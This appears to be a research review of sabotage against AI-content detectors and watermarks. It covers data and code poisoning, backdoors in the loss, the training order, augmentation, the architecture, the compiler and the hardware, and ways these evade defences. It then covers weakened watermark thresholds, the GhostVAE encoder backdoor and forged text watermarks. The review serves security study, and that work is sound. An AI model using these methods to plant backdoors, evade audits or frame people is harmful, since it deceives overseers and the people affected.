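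There is plenty of research on audio backdoors, but most of it concerns tasks other than detecting AI-made audio. The earlier attacks cited in *STEP* (2026), which proposes a way to detect audio backdoors, mainly target systems that recognise words or speakers. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one attack that altered recordings with voice-conversion software and succeeded 99.94% of the time with 1% of the training data poisoned. Another attack needed 5% to 10%. These results show that a voice system can learn a trigger from a small share of its training data, but they don't show whether a detector of cloned voices would do the same.

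The closest related work on faces concerns systems that check whether a live person is in front of a camera. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) used poisoned data to make such systems accept spoofed faces as "live" with little loss of overall accuracy, though the attack worked less well on some systems. These systems look for tricks such as a printed photograph, which may not involve AI. The evidence on video comes from deepfake detectors that examine faces frame by frame. Poisoning appears not to have been tested on detectors of fully generated video.

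### Text detectors: no deliberate poisoning so far

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that deliberately poisoned a detector of AI-written text. Many studies show people evading text detectors by rewording, but they don't measure how much poisoned data a detector could withstand.

In the nearest test to a poisoning attack, *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) flipped 10% of the training labels at random and found that its improved training method still worked. An attacker could do more damage with the same number of labels by changing them in one direction or tying them to a trigger. Random flips affect human and AI text alike and follow no pattern, so their effects partly cancel out.

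Backdoors work in other text classifiers. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) uses a style of writing as the trigger and leaves the labels correct. Its tests include programs that judge whether a film review is positive, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Detectors of AI text could be vulnerable to the same attack, but style is one of the main things they judge, and it is unclear whether that would help or hinder the attacker.

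Text detectors have already learned from data that was badly flawed even though no attacker had tampered with it. DetectRL, a popular dataset for training and testing them, contains text from four language models. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) searched the dataset's 56,000 entries for phrases that reveal a chatbot wrote the text and found them in 20,325. Almost 95% of the texts from one model, Claude-instant, began with "Here is" or a similar phrase. Other texts contained refusals, such as an apology for not writing a fake review.

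A detector trained on the Claude-instant texts relied heavily on these openings. When Dingfelder and Riess analysed which words had most influenced its answer for one text, words from the opening were among the top ten. They then got the detector to classify human writing as AI-made by putting a similar opening in front of it, so the phrase worked like a trigger even though nobody had planted it. Removing such phrases from the training data made this harder.

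The labels in DetectRL are not entirely reliable either. Shill and Nandi (2026) report in *Attacking Only Half the Data* that two of its ready-made subsets swap the human and machine labels on about a third of the entries for one class, so they used the raw files instead. An accidental error of this size puts far more wrong labels into a dataset than the attacks on face detectors did.

### When a detector learns the file format

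Image detectors can similarly learn to judge images by their file format. Cameras and websites usually save photographs as JPEGs, which discard fine detail to make files smaller and leave faint, regular marks. Dataset makers often save generated pictures as PNGs, which keep every pixel intact. A detector trained on such a dataset can reduce its errors by looking for JPEG marks, without learning anything about how generators work.

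Grommelt and colleagues found this mismatch in several widely used datasets and studied it in GenImage, which pairs photographs with pictures from eight generators. When they saved the generated test pictures as JPEGs, even at the high quality setting of 95, the detectors classified most of them as real. Average accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. A social network that compresses uploads would have unintentionally helped fakes pass as real.

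Grommelt and colleagues tested a detector trained on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator, on real portraits that had never been compressed. It wrongly flagged about 20% of them as AI-made. Saving the same portraits as JPEGs at quality 95 cut this to 5%, and at quality 60 to zero. The detector must therefore have been treating compression itself as a sign of authenticity. The earlier drop could also have occurred because compression destroyed the traces that generators leave, but that cannot explain this result, since real portraits contain no such traces.

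The researchers then trained new detectors on photographs already saved at quality 96 and on generated pictures they had compressed to the same level. The table gives average accuracy on compressed test pictures from all eight generators.

| JPEG quality of the test pictures | Trained on the original data | Trained with equal compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
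| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Equal compression helped, but at quality 60 the detectors still did little better than chance. It also barely improved their detection of content from generators absent from their training data.

That ability improved once the researchers corrected for picture size as well. Each generator in GenImage produces pictures of a single size, while the photographs vary. The detectors shrink every picture to the same dimensions, which leaves traces that reveal its original size. With size and compression both matched, average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, even though the corrected training sets were less than a quarter as large as the originals.

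Some scores fell after the correction because they had been too high. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion had done very well on Wukong, a generator whose pictures are the same size, but lost about seven points there. A flaw shared by the training and test data inflates a detector's test score, so a good score does not reveal the problem.

The networks in this study are dated, but other researchers soon used its finding. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests detectors on a version of GenImage with compressed fakes, and *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) compares results on compressed and uncompressed photographs.

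A saboteur could create the same fault by changing how a dataset stores its pictures while leaving every label correct. Anyone could then get a fake past the detector by saving it as a JPEG. Matching the formats and sizes of real and fake pictures would prevent this, though Grommelt and colleagues warn that other differences may remain. For example, Stable Diffusion can watermark its output, and a detector may learn to look for the watermark, which would not help it identify pictures from generators that do not add one.

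## Experiments on tampered training and generation code

A model can go wrong even when every example in its training set is genuine and correctly labelled, because what it learns also depends on the software that trains it. This software loads the examples, varies them, feeds them to the network and measures its errors. Other software prepares the finished model for use. Researchers have planted faults at each of these points. All their targets were classifiers, but none was a detector of AI-made content.

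### A second task hidden in the loss

A training program measures a model's errors with a loss, such as the squared error in Mage-Flow's training rule. After each batch, the program computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would change the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Someone who changes the loss code can therefore change what the model learns.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) studies an attacker who changes only that code. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model. The attacker does need to know the model's task and the general kind of data. White pixels, for example, make a poor trigger in photographs of the Arctic.

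While the victim trains the model, the altered code does four things with a batch:

1. It computes the normal loss.
2. It copies the examples, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the labels the attacker wants.
3. It computes a second loss on the copies.
4. It combines the two losses and returns one number, as the original code would.

The poisoned examples exist only in the computer's memory during training, so an audit of the dataset finds nothing. The combined loss is

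ℓ = α₀ · ℓ_main + α₁ · ℓ_backdoor

where the two coefficients add up to 1. If α₁ is too small, the model does not learn the backdoor. If it is too large, normal accuracy drops and the developer may notice. The right balance depends on the data and the model, which the attacker cannot see, so the code works it out during training. It computes a separate gradient for each loss and picks the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, with lengths of 3 for the main task and 1 for the backdoor. The shortest combination has coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9, and a small adjustment based on it lowers both losses by the same amount.

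The table compares clean models with backdoored ones. The object-recognition models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Normal task | Hidden task | Trigger | Normal accuracy | Accuracy on hidden task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise objects (trained from scratch) | Answer "hen" | Small pattern | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | Answer "hen" | One pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
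| Recognise objects (fine-tuned) | Answer "hen" | A toy in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Multiply the digits | Small pattern | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Count faces | Identify four people | One pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | Answer "positive" | A director's name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

In the film-review experiment, any review that mentions the director sets off the backdoor, so nobody has to plant a trigger when the model is in use. A text detector with a similar backdoor could label any text that mentions a certain company as human-written. The face-counting attack was the hardest because the code has to identify the people in each photograph to label its poisoned copies, either from information stored with the file or by running a face recogniser.

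Automatic balancing helped less than the theory might suggest. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also gave the number-reading model two backdoors at once, one for adding the digits and one for multiplying them. Compared with equal, fixed coefficients, automatic balancing raised normal accuracy from 94.5% to 96.0% and improved the backdoors by only about two percentage points. An attacker who guessed equal coefficients would have done nearly as well in this case.

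### Getting past the defences of the time

The same trick can hide a backdoor from a known defence. The attacker adds a third loss that penalises the model for whatever the defence looks for. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested one defence from each of three families:

- **Searching for a trigger.** This defence looks for a small change that makes the model give the same answer for every picture. The altered code ran the same search during training and taught the model to resist the changes it found, which is adversarial training turned against the defender. Normal accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points.
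- **Checking what the model looks at.** A backdoored model relies heavily on the part of the picture that contains the trigger. The code penalised this, at a cost of 0.3 points.
- **Limiting unusual examples.** This defence caps the influence of each example and adds noise to the gradients. The settings were strong enough to stop ordinary data poisoning at a poison rate of 1%. They did not stop the altered code, which added the backdoor loss to every batch.

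The backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time in all three tests. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concluded that code poisoning could evade any known defence. That is a broad claim to base on three defences, all from 2020 or earlier. Their other argument, which has held up better, is that these defences are meant for people who distrust their data or their supplier, so a developer who trains on trusted data has no obvious reason to run them.

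Later researchers used code poisoning to steal data. In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own machines and send back only the changes to it, to keep their data private. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a few lines to the training code that made the model memorise the participants' pictures. The server could then recover nearly 512 small pictures per attack. The attack is not blind, because the attacker runs the server and receives the results, but it shows that altered code can make a model store whole pictures while it appears to train normally.

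### The order of the examples

Training programs serve examples in random order so that each batch roughly represents the whole dataset. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only which genuine examples the model was trained on and when. Their code trains a separate small model on the same batches, uses its losses to rank the examples by difficulty, and can then serve them in an order such as easy to hard. Each batch adjusts the network to fit its own examples, and in a hostile order those adjustments no longer average out.

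On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. The models reached those scores in the first pass through the data, when the code was still collecting examples and had not begun to rearrange them. In later passes, accuracy was little better than chance. A milder attack kept the contents of each batch and changed only the order of the batches, which left accuracy at 78–80%. When the program drew fresh batches for every pass, as many programs do, the milder attack lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

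A brief attack could have a lasting effect. When an attacker chose the order of the training data for only the tenth of 100 passes, the model was still about three percentage points less accurate at the end of training.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors by reordering training data. Their code trained the model only on genuine, correctly labelled pictures, chosen so that their combined gradient resembled that of a poisoned batch. With access to the victim's model, the best trigger worked 91% of the time on average. Without access, it worked 49–68% of the time, and another trigger worked only 16–18% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Both triggers affected about 30% of the picture, so people would see them easily. The attack on the loss is much more effective, but reordering leaves even less for an inspector to find.

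### Varied copies and random numbers

Developers often enlarge a dataset by augmentation, training on rotated, blurred or otherwise varied copies of the pictures. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote augmentation routines that also plant a backdoor. The simplest applies an ordinary transformation, such as a rotation, to some of the pictures and changes their labels. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with this routine put every rotated picture in the attacker's chosen class. Its accuracy on normal pictures was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% for a clean model.

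Anyone who checked the labels after augmentation could discover that attack, so Rance and colleagues built two others that don't change the labels. In the first, a small image generator produces the varied copies and sometimes draws a picture of a different class with the trigger on it. The code looks harmless because the backdoor is in the generator's weights. The second attack chooses the settings of ordinary transformations, which should be random, so that the resulting gradient imitates that of a poisoned batch.

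A saboteur who controlled the augmentation code that pastes faces together would control everything a blending detector learns about fakes.

Random numbers are also involved in some safety checks. Randomised smoothing is a method of certifying that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. The program adds random noise to many copies of the input and counts the answers. If the most common answer has probability *p_A* and the runner-up *p_B*, the answer is safe against any change smaller than

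R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*) )

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64. If the noise stays too close to the original input, the same classifier might seem to give its top answer 99% of the time and the runner-up 1%, and R would rise to 1.16.

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) changed one bit in every 64 produced by a common random number generator. The change made a classifier's certified safety wrong by a factor of up to 81, yet the generator still passed the randomness tests that NIST recommends. The attack left the classifier itself unchanged, whereas the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in random numbers alters the model.

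### The plan of the network

A network's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections, is also code, and developers often copy it from public projects. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, added a connection from the input picture straight to a late layer. Fixed arithmetic along this path gives almost zero for a normal picture, but for one with a small checkerboard pattern it gives numbers large enough to overwhelm the normal signal.

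The path uses no learned weights, so retraining does not remove it. On CIFAR-10, a backdoored model classified 80.2% of normal pictures correctly but only 10.0% of pictures with the pattern, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture on photographs of faces, and the pattern again reduced accuracy to chance. Two kinds of backdoor stored in the weights disappeared when the models were retrained in the same way.

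This attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives, because that depends on weights that do not exist yet. The pattern might make a detector label every fake as human-made or every photograph as AI-made, and the attacker would have to test it to find out which.

### The compiler and the chip

Before using a model, developers often run it through a compiler, a program that translates it into fast machine code for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered a widely used compiler to add code that checks the input for a trigger and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer. The attack worked every time and had no effect on normal inputs. Auditing the data, weights and architecture will not reveal the backdoor, because it does not exist until the compiler runs.

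Testing the compiled model is unlikely to help either. The trigger for pictures is one of 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to try, and the one for text does not occur in Wikipedia. When Clifford and colleagues converted one compiled model back into readable code, the backdoor took up about 600 lines out of tens of thousands. However, JPEG compression or a little added noise could destroy the picture trigger, so this version of the backdoor might often fail on pictures that a social network has compressed.

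Two newer studies describe attacks that use no malicious software, so neither is code poisoning in the strict sense. The attacker prepares the model's weights and relies on the way genuine compilers and chips round numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sum that should equal exactly 1 but comes to 0.99999994 on one Nvidia chip and 0.99999905 on another.

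Compilers reorder a model's operations to make it run faster, which usually changes its outputs by less than a millionth. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models with an internal threshold set between the values that an input with the trigger produces before and after compilation. Such an input crosses the threshold only in the compiled model, where the later layers then produce the attacker's chosen output. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect, and four backdoor scanners rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked 97–100% of the time on six image classifiers with three compilers, and 99% of the time on text classifiers.

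The team also examined 100 of the most popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face. For 31 of them, it found inputs for which compiling the model changed its answer. The researchers had to search for these inputs, which lie almost exactly on the border between two answers, so the result is evidence of fragility rather than sabotage.

Möller and colleagues altered an image classifier so that its answer for a chosen picture depended on the graphics chip it ran on. They adjusted the classifier until the picture lay close to the boundary between two answers, then tried small changes to the weights until the result differed between two chips. This succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of chips that did not compute identically, and the models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack works only on pictures chosen in advance, and it became ineffective with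 more than four. Someone could still use it to get one important fake past a platform's detector, while an investigator running the same detector on another chip would see the fake flagged.

### Why ordinary tests miss these changes

Programmers usually test software by comparing its output with a known right answer, such as a correctly sorted list. A training program has no single right answer, because the starting weights, the order of the examples and the rounding on the chip can all vary, so two runs of the same correct code produce slightly different models. Testers therefore tend to check only what stays the same between runs.

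Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three popular libraries, fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, and found that their tests checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contains), not its value. A poisoned loss has the right shape, so it would pass these tests. The libraries may have better tests now. Gong and colleagues repeated the criticism in 2024, but they named the same three libraries, so they probably didn't check independently.

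Measuring the finished model's accuracy reveals only large faults. In the film-review experiment, clean models scored between 90.7% and 91.4%. Models trained with a version of the attack that needed less computation, poisoning half the examples in a tenth of the batches, scored between 90.4% and 91.2%. A developer who got 91.0% could not tell whether the code was poisoned, and one who got 90.4% would probably blame bad luck. The poisoned code also needs extra time and memory, but both vary with the hardware and settings, so only someone who knew the normal figures would become suspicious.

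Automatic code scanners look for familiar mistakes, such as writing outside a block of memory. Clifford and colleagues point out that their backdoor contains no such mistake. The added code runs correctly but does something the developer does not want. A person reading it line by line could recognise this, but people often miss things. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an extra path in a network. Accidental bugs can go unnoticed for the same reasons.

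### How far the results apply to generators

All the success rates above come from classifiers, but Childress and colleagues cite demonstrations of hidden paths in large language models and of backdoors in diffusion models. Altered code could also change the training rule, as BadDiffusion did, but BadDiffusion's attacker was not limited to one piece of code running unseen on someone else's computer.

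To make an image generator draw a chosen picture, a blind attack would have to supply that picture in the form the victim's autoencoder uses, which the attacker may not know. Backdooring a classifier is easier because the code only has to supply a wrong label, such as "hen", that is already on the classifier's list. Spoiling a concept in an image generator should also be easier, because the code could mismatch pictures and captions already in the batch. Text generators are closer to classifiers, but a backdoor planted in pretraining would still have to survive fine-tuning.

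A slowdown in training could also reveal the attack, because poisoning the loss means running the network at least once more on each affected batch. A student fine-tuning a small classifier may not notice the delay, but a company that rents thousands of chips for a training run probably watches training speed closely.

Tampering with the code that runs a finished generator is simpler, because the attacker does not have to teach the model anything. The program could swap the picture whenever a prompt contained the trigger, much as the altered compiler swaps a classifier's answer. This would almost certainly work, but the classifier experiments do not show how long such a change would last in a public project, where anyone can read the code.

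The experiments therefore support the claim that a few altered lines could sabotage an open-source generator, but they do not justify claiming a 99% success rate or assuming that the generator's other pictures would look as good as before. They also did not test getting the change into a project that other people use. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, for instance, put their film-review attack into their own copy of the transformers library.

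## Experiments on sabotaged watermark tools

A watermark works only if the detection tool looks for the same signal that the embedding tool hides and decodes it correctly. A saboteur can cause a mismatch by tampering with either tool. The simplest failures can be predicted without an experiment, because detection is a statistical test whose error rates can be calculated.

### Counting matching bits

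*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical test for a watermark. Every picture from the generator carries the same secret string of 48 bits (zeros and ones). The detection tool, a trained network, reads 48 bits from any picture and counts how many match the secret string. If the count reaches a threshold, the tool flags the picture as AI-made.

An unmarked picture contains no string, so each bit that the tool reads is like a coin toss, and about 24 match by chance. The probability of at least τ matches is

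P(τ) = ( C(48, τ) + C(48, τ + 1) + … + C(48, 48) ) / 2⁴⁸

where C(48, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 48. For 40 matches this gives 1.7 in a million, and for 41 it gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.2 million. A provider that wants a false positive rate below one in a million therefore has to require at least 41 matches. If the provider gives 1,000 customers a different string each, an unmarked picture has 1,000 chances to match one of them, and the threshold rises to 44.

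The table shows the effects of tampering with this test. According to *The Stable Signature*, the tool reads 99% of bits correctly in fresh pictures and 88% after strong JPEG compression. The table is based on the assumption that the tool misreads each bit independently, at rates of 1% and 12% respectively.

| Fault | Fresh marked pictures flagged | Compressed marked pictures flagged | Unmarked photographs flagged |
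| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (threshold 41) | Nearly all | 79% | 0.00003% |
| Embedding tool switched off | 0.00003% | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
| Tools use unrelated keys | 0.00003% | 0.00003% | 0.00003% |
| Threshold lowered to 32 | Nearly all | Nearly all | 1.5% |
| Threshold raised to 44 | Nearly all | 30% | Almost none |

Giving the embedding and detection tools different keys has the same effect as switching off the embedding tool. Two unrelated keys agree on about half their bits, so even a perfectly read mark produces about 24 matches. To measure this with text, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, gave three language models separate watermarks and ran each model's detection tool on the output of all three, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%. Each tool flagged 91–92% of the text from its own model but only 0.4–1.3% of the text from the other two.

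A developer can catch both faults by generating a few pictures and checking that the detection tool flags them. A careful saboteur would therefore leave the mark out of only some pictures. If the embedding tool skips one picture in 100, a test of 20 pictures has an 82% chance of missing the fault.

This check would not reveal a changed threshold. Raising the threshold to 44 would mainly affect compressed pictures, and a saboteur could defend the change as a precaution against false accusations. Lowering it to 37 would make the tool flag one in 9,000 unmarked photographs. A tester with 1,000 photographs would probably see no false flags, but a platform that checks ten million would get about 1,100 of them instead of three.

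The calculation also depends on the bits read from unmarked pictures behaving like fair coin tosses. At first, one bit came out as 1 in 95% of pictures. The Stable Signature team added a correction to the detection tool, which lowered the highest share for any bit to 68%. The calculated false positive rate then closely matched the measured rate on 1.4 million photographs. Someone who removed the correction could make the real rate differ from the calculated one without changing the threshold.

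### A separate step, or a mark in the weights

The simplest watermark design adds the mark to the finished picture. It works with any generator, but anyone who runs an open-source generator can skip that step. Fernandez and colleagues note that disabling the watermark in Stable Diffusion took changing one line of source code. A saboteur who got such a change into a popular copy of the software would disable the mark for everyone who installed that copy.

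Stable Signature stores the watermark in the generator's weights, so the code contains no separate watermarking step to delete. The developer first trains a network to read bits from pictures, then fine-tunes the generator's decoder until its pictures contain a chosen string of bits. The fine-tuning uses fewer than 500 pictures and takes a minute on one graphics card. However, if the unmarked decoder is already public, anyone can replace the marked one with it.

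Retraining can also erase the mark. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, fine-tuned a marked decoder to reproduce ordinary photographs without the mark. The decoder stopped adding the mark and its pictures stayed sharp, whereas an earlier attempt by the Stable Signature team had blurred them. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When There Is No Decoder*, found that an attacker without the detection tool can still damage the mark by fine-tuning the generator or blurring its pictures. After the most effective attack, the tool read only 48% of the bits correctly, no better than guessing.

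Language models have the same problem. A company that runs its own model can favor certain tokens as the model writes, but someone who downloads the weights can skip that step. Xue and colleagues' method, OpenMark, therefore trains the preference into the weights. Earlier methods taught a model to imitate a fixed rule, which it learned only partly, while the detection tool still tested for the original rule. OpenMark trains the model and the rule together, so the tool tests for what the model has learned. It also trains the model to resist weight changes that would erase the mark.

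The next table shows how much watermarked text the tools still detected, at a false positive rate of 1%, after changes to a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Change to the model | OpenMark | Best earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 84% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 79–91% | 81–83% |
| Half the weights removed | 84–89% | 78–80% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 28% | 14% |
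| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 300 steps | 43% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 17% | 8% |

Watermarks in a model's weights survive compression much better than retraining. For example, Stable Signature's tool still read 99% of the bits after the decoder's weights were rounded to 4 bits. The fine-tuning on mathematics was not designed to remove watermarks. People often fine-tune and merge open models, so a missing watermark is weak evidence of sabotage, and a saboteur could pass off deliberate removal as routine fine-tuning.

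### A mark in the starting noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise, which can also carry a watermark. *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to put one there. Tree-Ring hides a pattern of concentric circles in the noise's frequencies. Gaussian Shading uses encrypted bits to set the sign of each number in the noise. PRC watermarks, named after pseudorandom error-correcting codes, also set the signs, but follow a code that looks random to anyone without the key.

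The mark spreads through the whole picture as the generator removes the noise. To find it, the detection tool has to run the process backwards:

1. The autoencoder's encoder turns the picture into a latent.
2. The generator's network works back from the latent to an estimate of the starting noise.
3. The tool compares the estimate with the secret pattern or code.

These schemes can tolerate many errors. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, Gaussian Shading stores a 256-bit message by repeating each bit 64 times, and the tool takes a majority vote among the copies. Even if the tool misreads 30% of the signs at random, it recovers each bit correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

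Someone who runs an open-source generator can avoid these marks by starting from ordinary noise, just as they could skip a separate watermarking step. The marks are therefore better suited to companies that run the generator themselves. But the detection tool depends on a trained encoder, which someone could tamper with.

### GhostVAE: a backdoor in the encoder

Liu and colleagues built GhostVAE, a backdoor that makes a detection tool miss watermarked pictures. In their scenario, a dishonest company offers an image generator with an approved watermark. An auditor inspects the weights, checks that the tool finds the watermark, and lets the company operate. The company then gives its collaborators a trigger, a faint fixed pattern that they add to their pictures before posting them. The tool no longer finds the watermark in those pictures, although the watermark is still there.

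The encoder is a good place for this backdoor because making a picture from a prompt does not use it. The generator needs only the denoising network and the decoder, which GhostVAE does not modify, so the generated pictures do not change. But detection starts with the encoder, and every later step depends on the latent it produces.

When the trigger is present, the tampered encoder produces a latent with its signs reversed. Repeating each bit 64 times does not help, because the copies fail together instead of at random. The reversal also leaves the overall spread of values about the same, so the latents do not look unusual.

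The researchers tested the attack on three generators with all three schemes, using 1,000 prompts that had played no part in building the backdoor.

| Generator | Watermark | Detected with the original encoder | Detected with the tampered encoder, no trigger | Missed with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Tree-Ring | 96.8% | 93.5% | 88.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Gaussian Shading | 95.9% | 98.7% | 86.0% |
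| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PRC | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SDXL | Tree-Ring | 98.1% | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| SDXL | Gaussian Shading | 98.6% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| SDXL | PRC | 94.0% | 86.4% | 99.0% |
| FLUX.1 | Tree-Ring | 94.5% | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| FLUX.1 | Gaussian Shading | 99.8% | 100% | 92.5% |
| FLUX.1 | PRC | 99.7% | 99.6% | 96.0% |

The attack success rate averaged 94.6%. Without the trigger, the tampered tools detected an average of 94.4% of marked pictures, compared with 97.5% for the original tools. An auditor would probably not notice a gap of three percentage points, but the gap for SDXL was 8 to 12 points, which might arouse suspicion if the auditor knew how well the original encoder performed.

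Most of the effect comes from the backdoor. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and PRC watermarks, the same kind of pattern made an untampered encoder miss the watermark 32% of the time at normal strength and 4% at a quarter of that strength. The tampered encoder missed it every time at both strengths. Adding the pattern takes a fraction of a millisecond. The best competing method, which removes the watermark from each image separately, took almost three minutes per image and damaged the image more.

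### Seventeen defences

Liu and colleagues tried seventeen defences against GhostVAE. Seven of them alter the picture before detection by adding noise, compressing, resizing, cropping or rotating it, partly regenerating it with a diffusion model, or posting it on X and downloading it again. In tests of these seven with PRC marks, the tool still missed 99–100% of pictures with the trigger.

Some of those tests also show that PRC marks are fragile. Cropping away 2% of a picture reduced detection from 100% to 2% even without the trigger, and rotating it by one degree reduced detection to 20%. Anyone could evade this version of the watermark by cropping a picture slightly, without a backdoor, so GhostVAE would matter more for a scheme that survives such edits.

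Six defences try to repair the encoder by removing suspicious parts or training it further on clean pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor. Harsher methods ruined the tool's ability to find any watermarks before they removed the backdoor.

Another three methods look for signs of tampering in the encoder's output. A classifier trained on 100 clean and 100 tampered encoders labelled all 20 new tampered encoders as clean. A method that sorts pictures into two groups by the encoder's internal signals separated triggered from normal pictures with 50–53% accuracy, about as well as guessing. A statistical comparison of latents flagged both clean and triggered pictures.

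The remaining defence replaces the encoder with one of the same design but different weights. This cut the attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 30–35%, while the tool still found 94–100% of marks in normal pictures. When the researchers designed the trigger to work on more than one encoder, the rate rose to 55–62%. Replacing the encoder is therefore the most useful of the seventeen defences, but it does not solve the problem. It also requires a compatible encoder from someone other than the suspect. One exists for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but there may not be one for a company's private generator.

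None of the seventeen was a two-sided test, which flags a picture when unusually few bits match as well as when unusually many do. An unmarked picture should match about half the bits, so a count near zero would be as unusual as one near the maximum. Whether a two-sided test would catch GhostVAE depends on how accurately the estimated noise preserves the reversed signs.

The attack works only if the company's own encoder does the checking. Liu and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party train the encoder and recording a cryptographic hash of the file so that nobody can swap it unnoticed. The hash confirms only that the file is the one the auditor approved, so an encoder that already contained the backdoor would still pass. They also note that some new generators work directly on pixels and have no encoder to attack, though watermarks for these generators are little studied.

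### Forged marks

A saboteur can also make a detection tool flag content it should not. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) forged the marks of three text watermarks without breaking into any system. The language models they used are now old, but their easiest attack exploits a watermark's ability to survive editing, which designers want.

Suppose the key favors half of all tokens. An unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 100 favored ones, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The detection tool flags a text if its count is more than four standard deviations above average, which here means at least 129 favored tokens. A marked text might contain 142, or 5.9 standard deviations above average. If someone inserts 40 tokens of abuse into the marked text, about 20 of them will be favored by chance, bringing the total to 162 out of 240. With a fixed list of favored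 tokens, that is still 5.4 standard deviations above the average for 240 unmarked tokens, so the tool attributes the abuse to the model.

The researchers could typically insert offensive words amounting to more than 20% of the original text before the watermark disappeared. They also had GPT-4 make texts false by changing fewer than three words in each. With one of the watermarks, the tool still flagged 94% of the altered texts as watermarked. The researchers read 100 of these texts and found that 92 were fluent but wrong. In one example, the changes turned the model's accurate biography of Alan Turing into one of an American born in 1950 without affecting its watermark score.

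The second attack needs only a public detection tool that returns a score. The attacker generates text with a different language model and, at each step, picks whichever of the likely next tokens gives the highest score. This succeeded 98% of the time against two of the watermarks and 85% against the third, with about three queries per token, or about 600 for a forged text of 200 tokens.

Attackers can also forge a watermark by collecting enough marked text to work out which tokens the key favors. With 2.2 million tokens, this succeeded 91% of the time against a single key. Rotating among three keys cut the rate to 13% but made it easier to get unmarked text from the model, because a user can repeat a prompt many times and average out the keys' preferences. This worked 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% of the time with over seven.

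The first attack starts with a model's output and the second with a new text from another model, so none of these experiments put a watermark on a text that a person had already written. To frame a student, an attacker would have to reword the student's essay until its watermark score rose, and the result would no longer be exactly what the student wrote.

Genuine photographs are easier to falsely mark as AI-generated, because anyone with an embedding tool that works on finished pictures can use it to add the watermark. A Stable Signature decoder could probably serve the same purpose, since it is trained to decode compressed photographs into marked copies. If so, releasing the decoder would let anyone forge its mark.

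Outsiders can forge watermarks that are placed in the starting noise. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) describes how an attacker can take one marked picture, estimate its starting noise with a different generator, and make a new picture that carries the same mark. An innocent customer could then be blamed for the new picture. The estimate introduces a distortion, which limits how good such forgeries can be. *CSGuard* (2026) and *Reject and Report* (2026) propose watermarks that resist forgery or make it evident.

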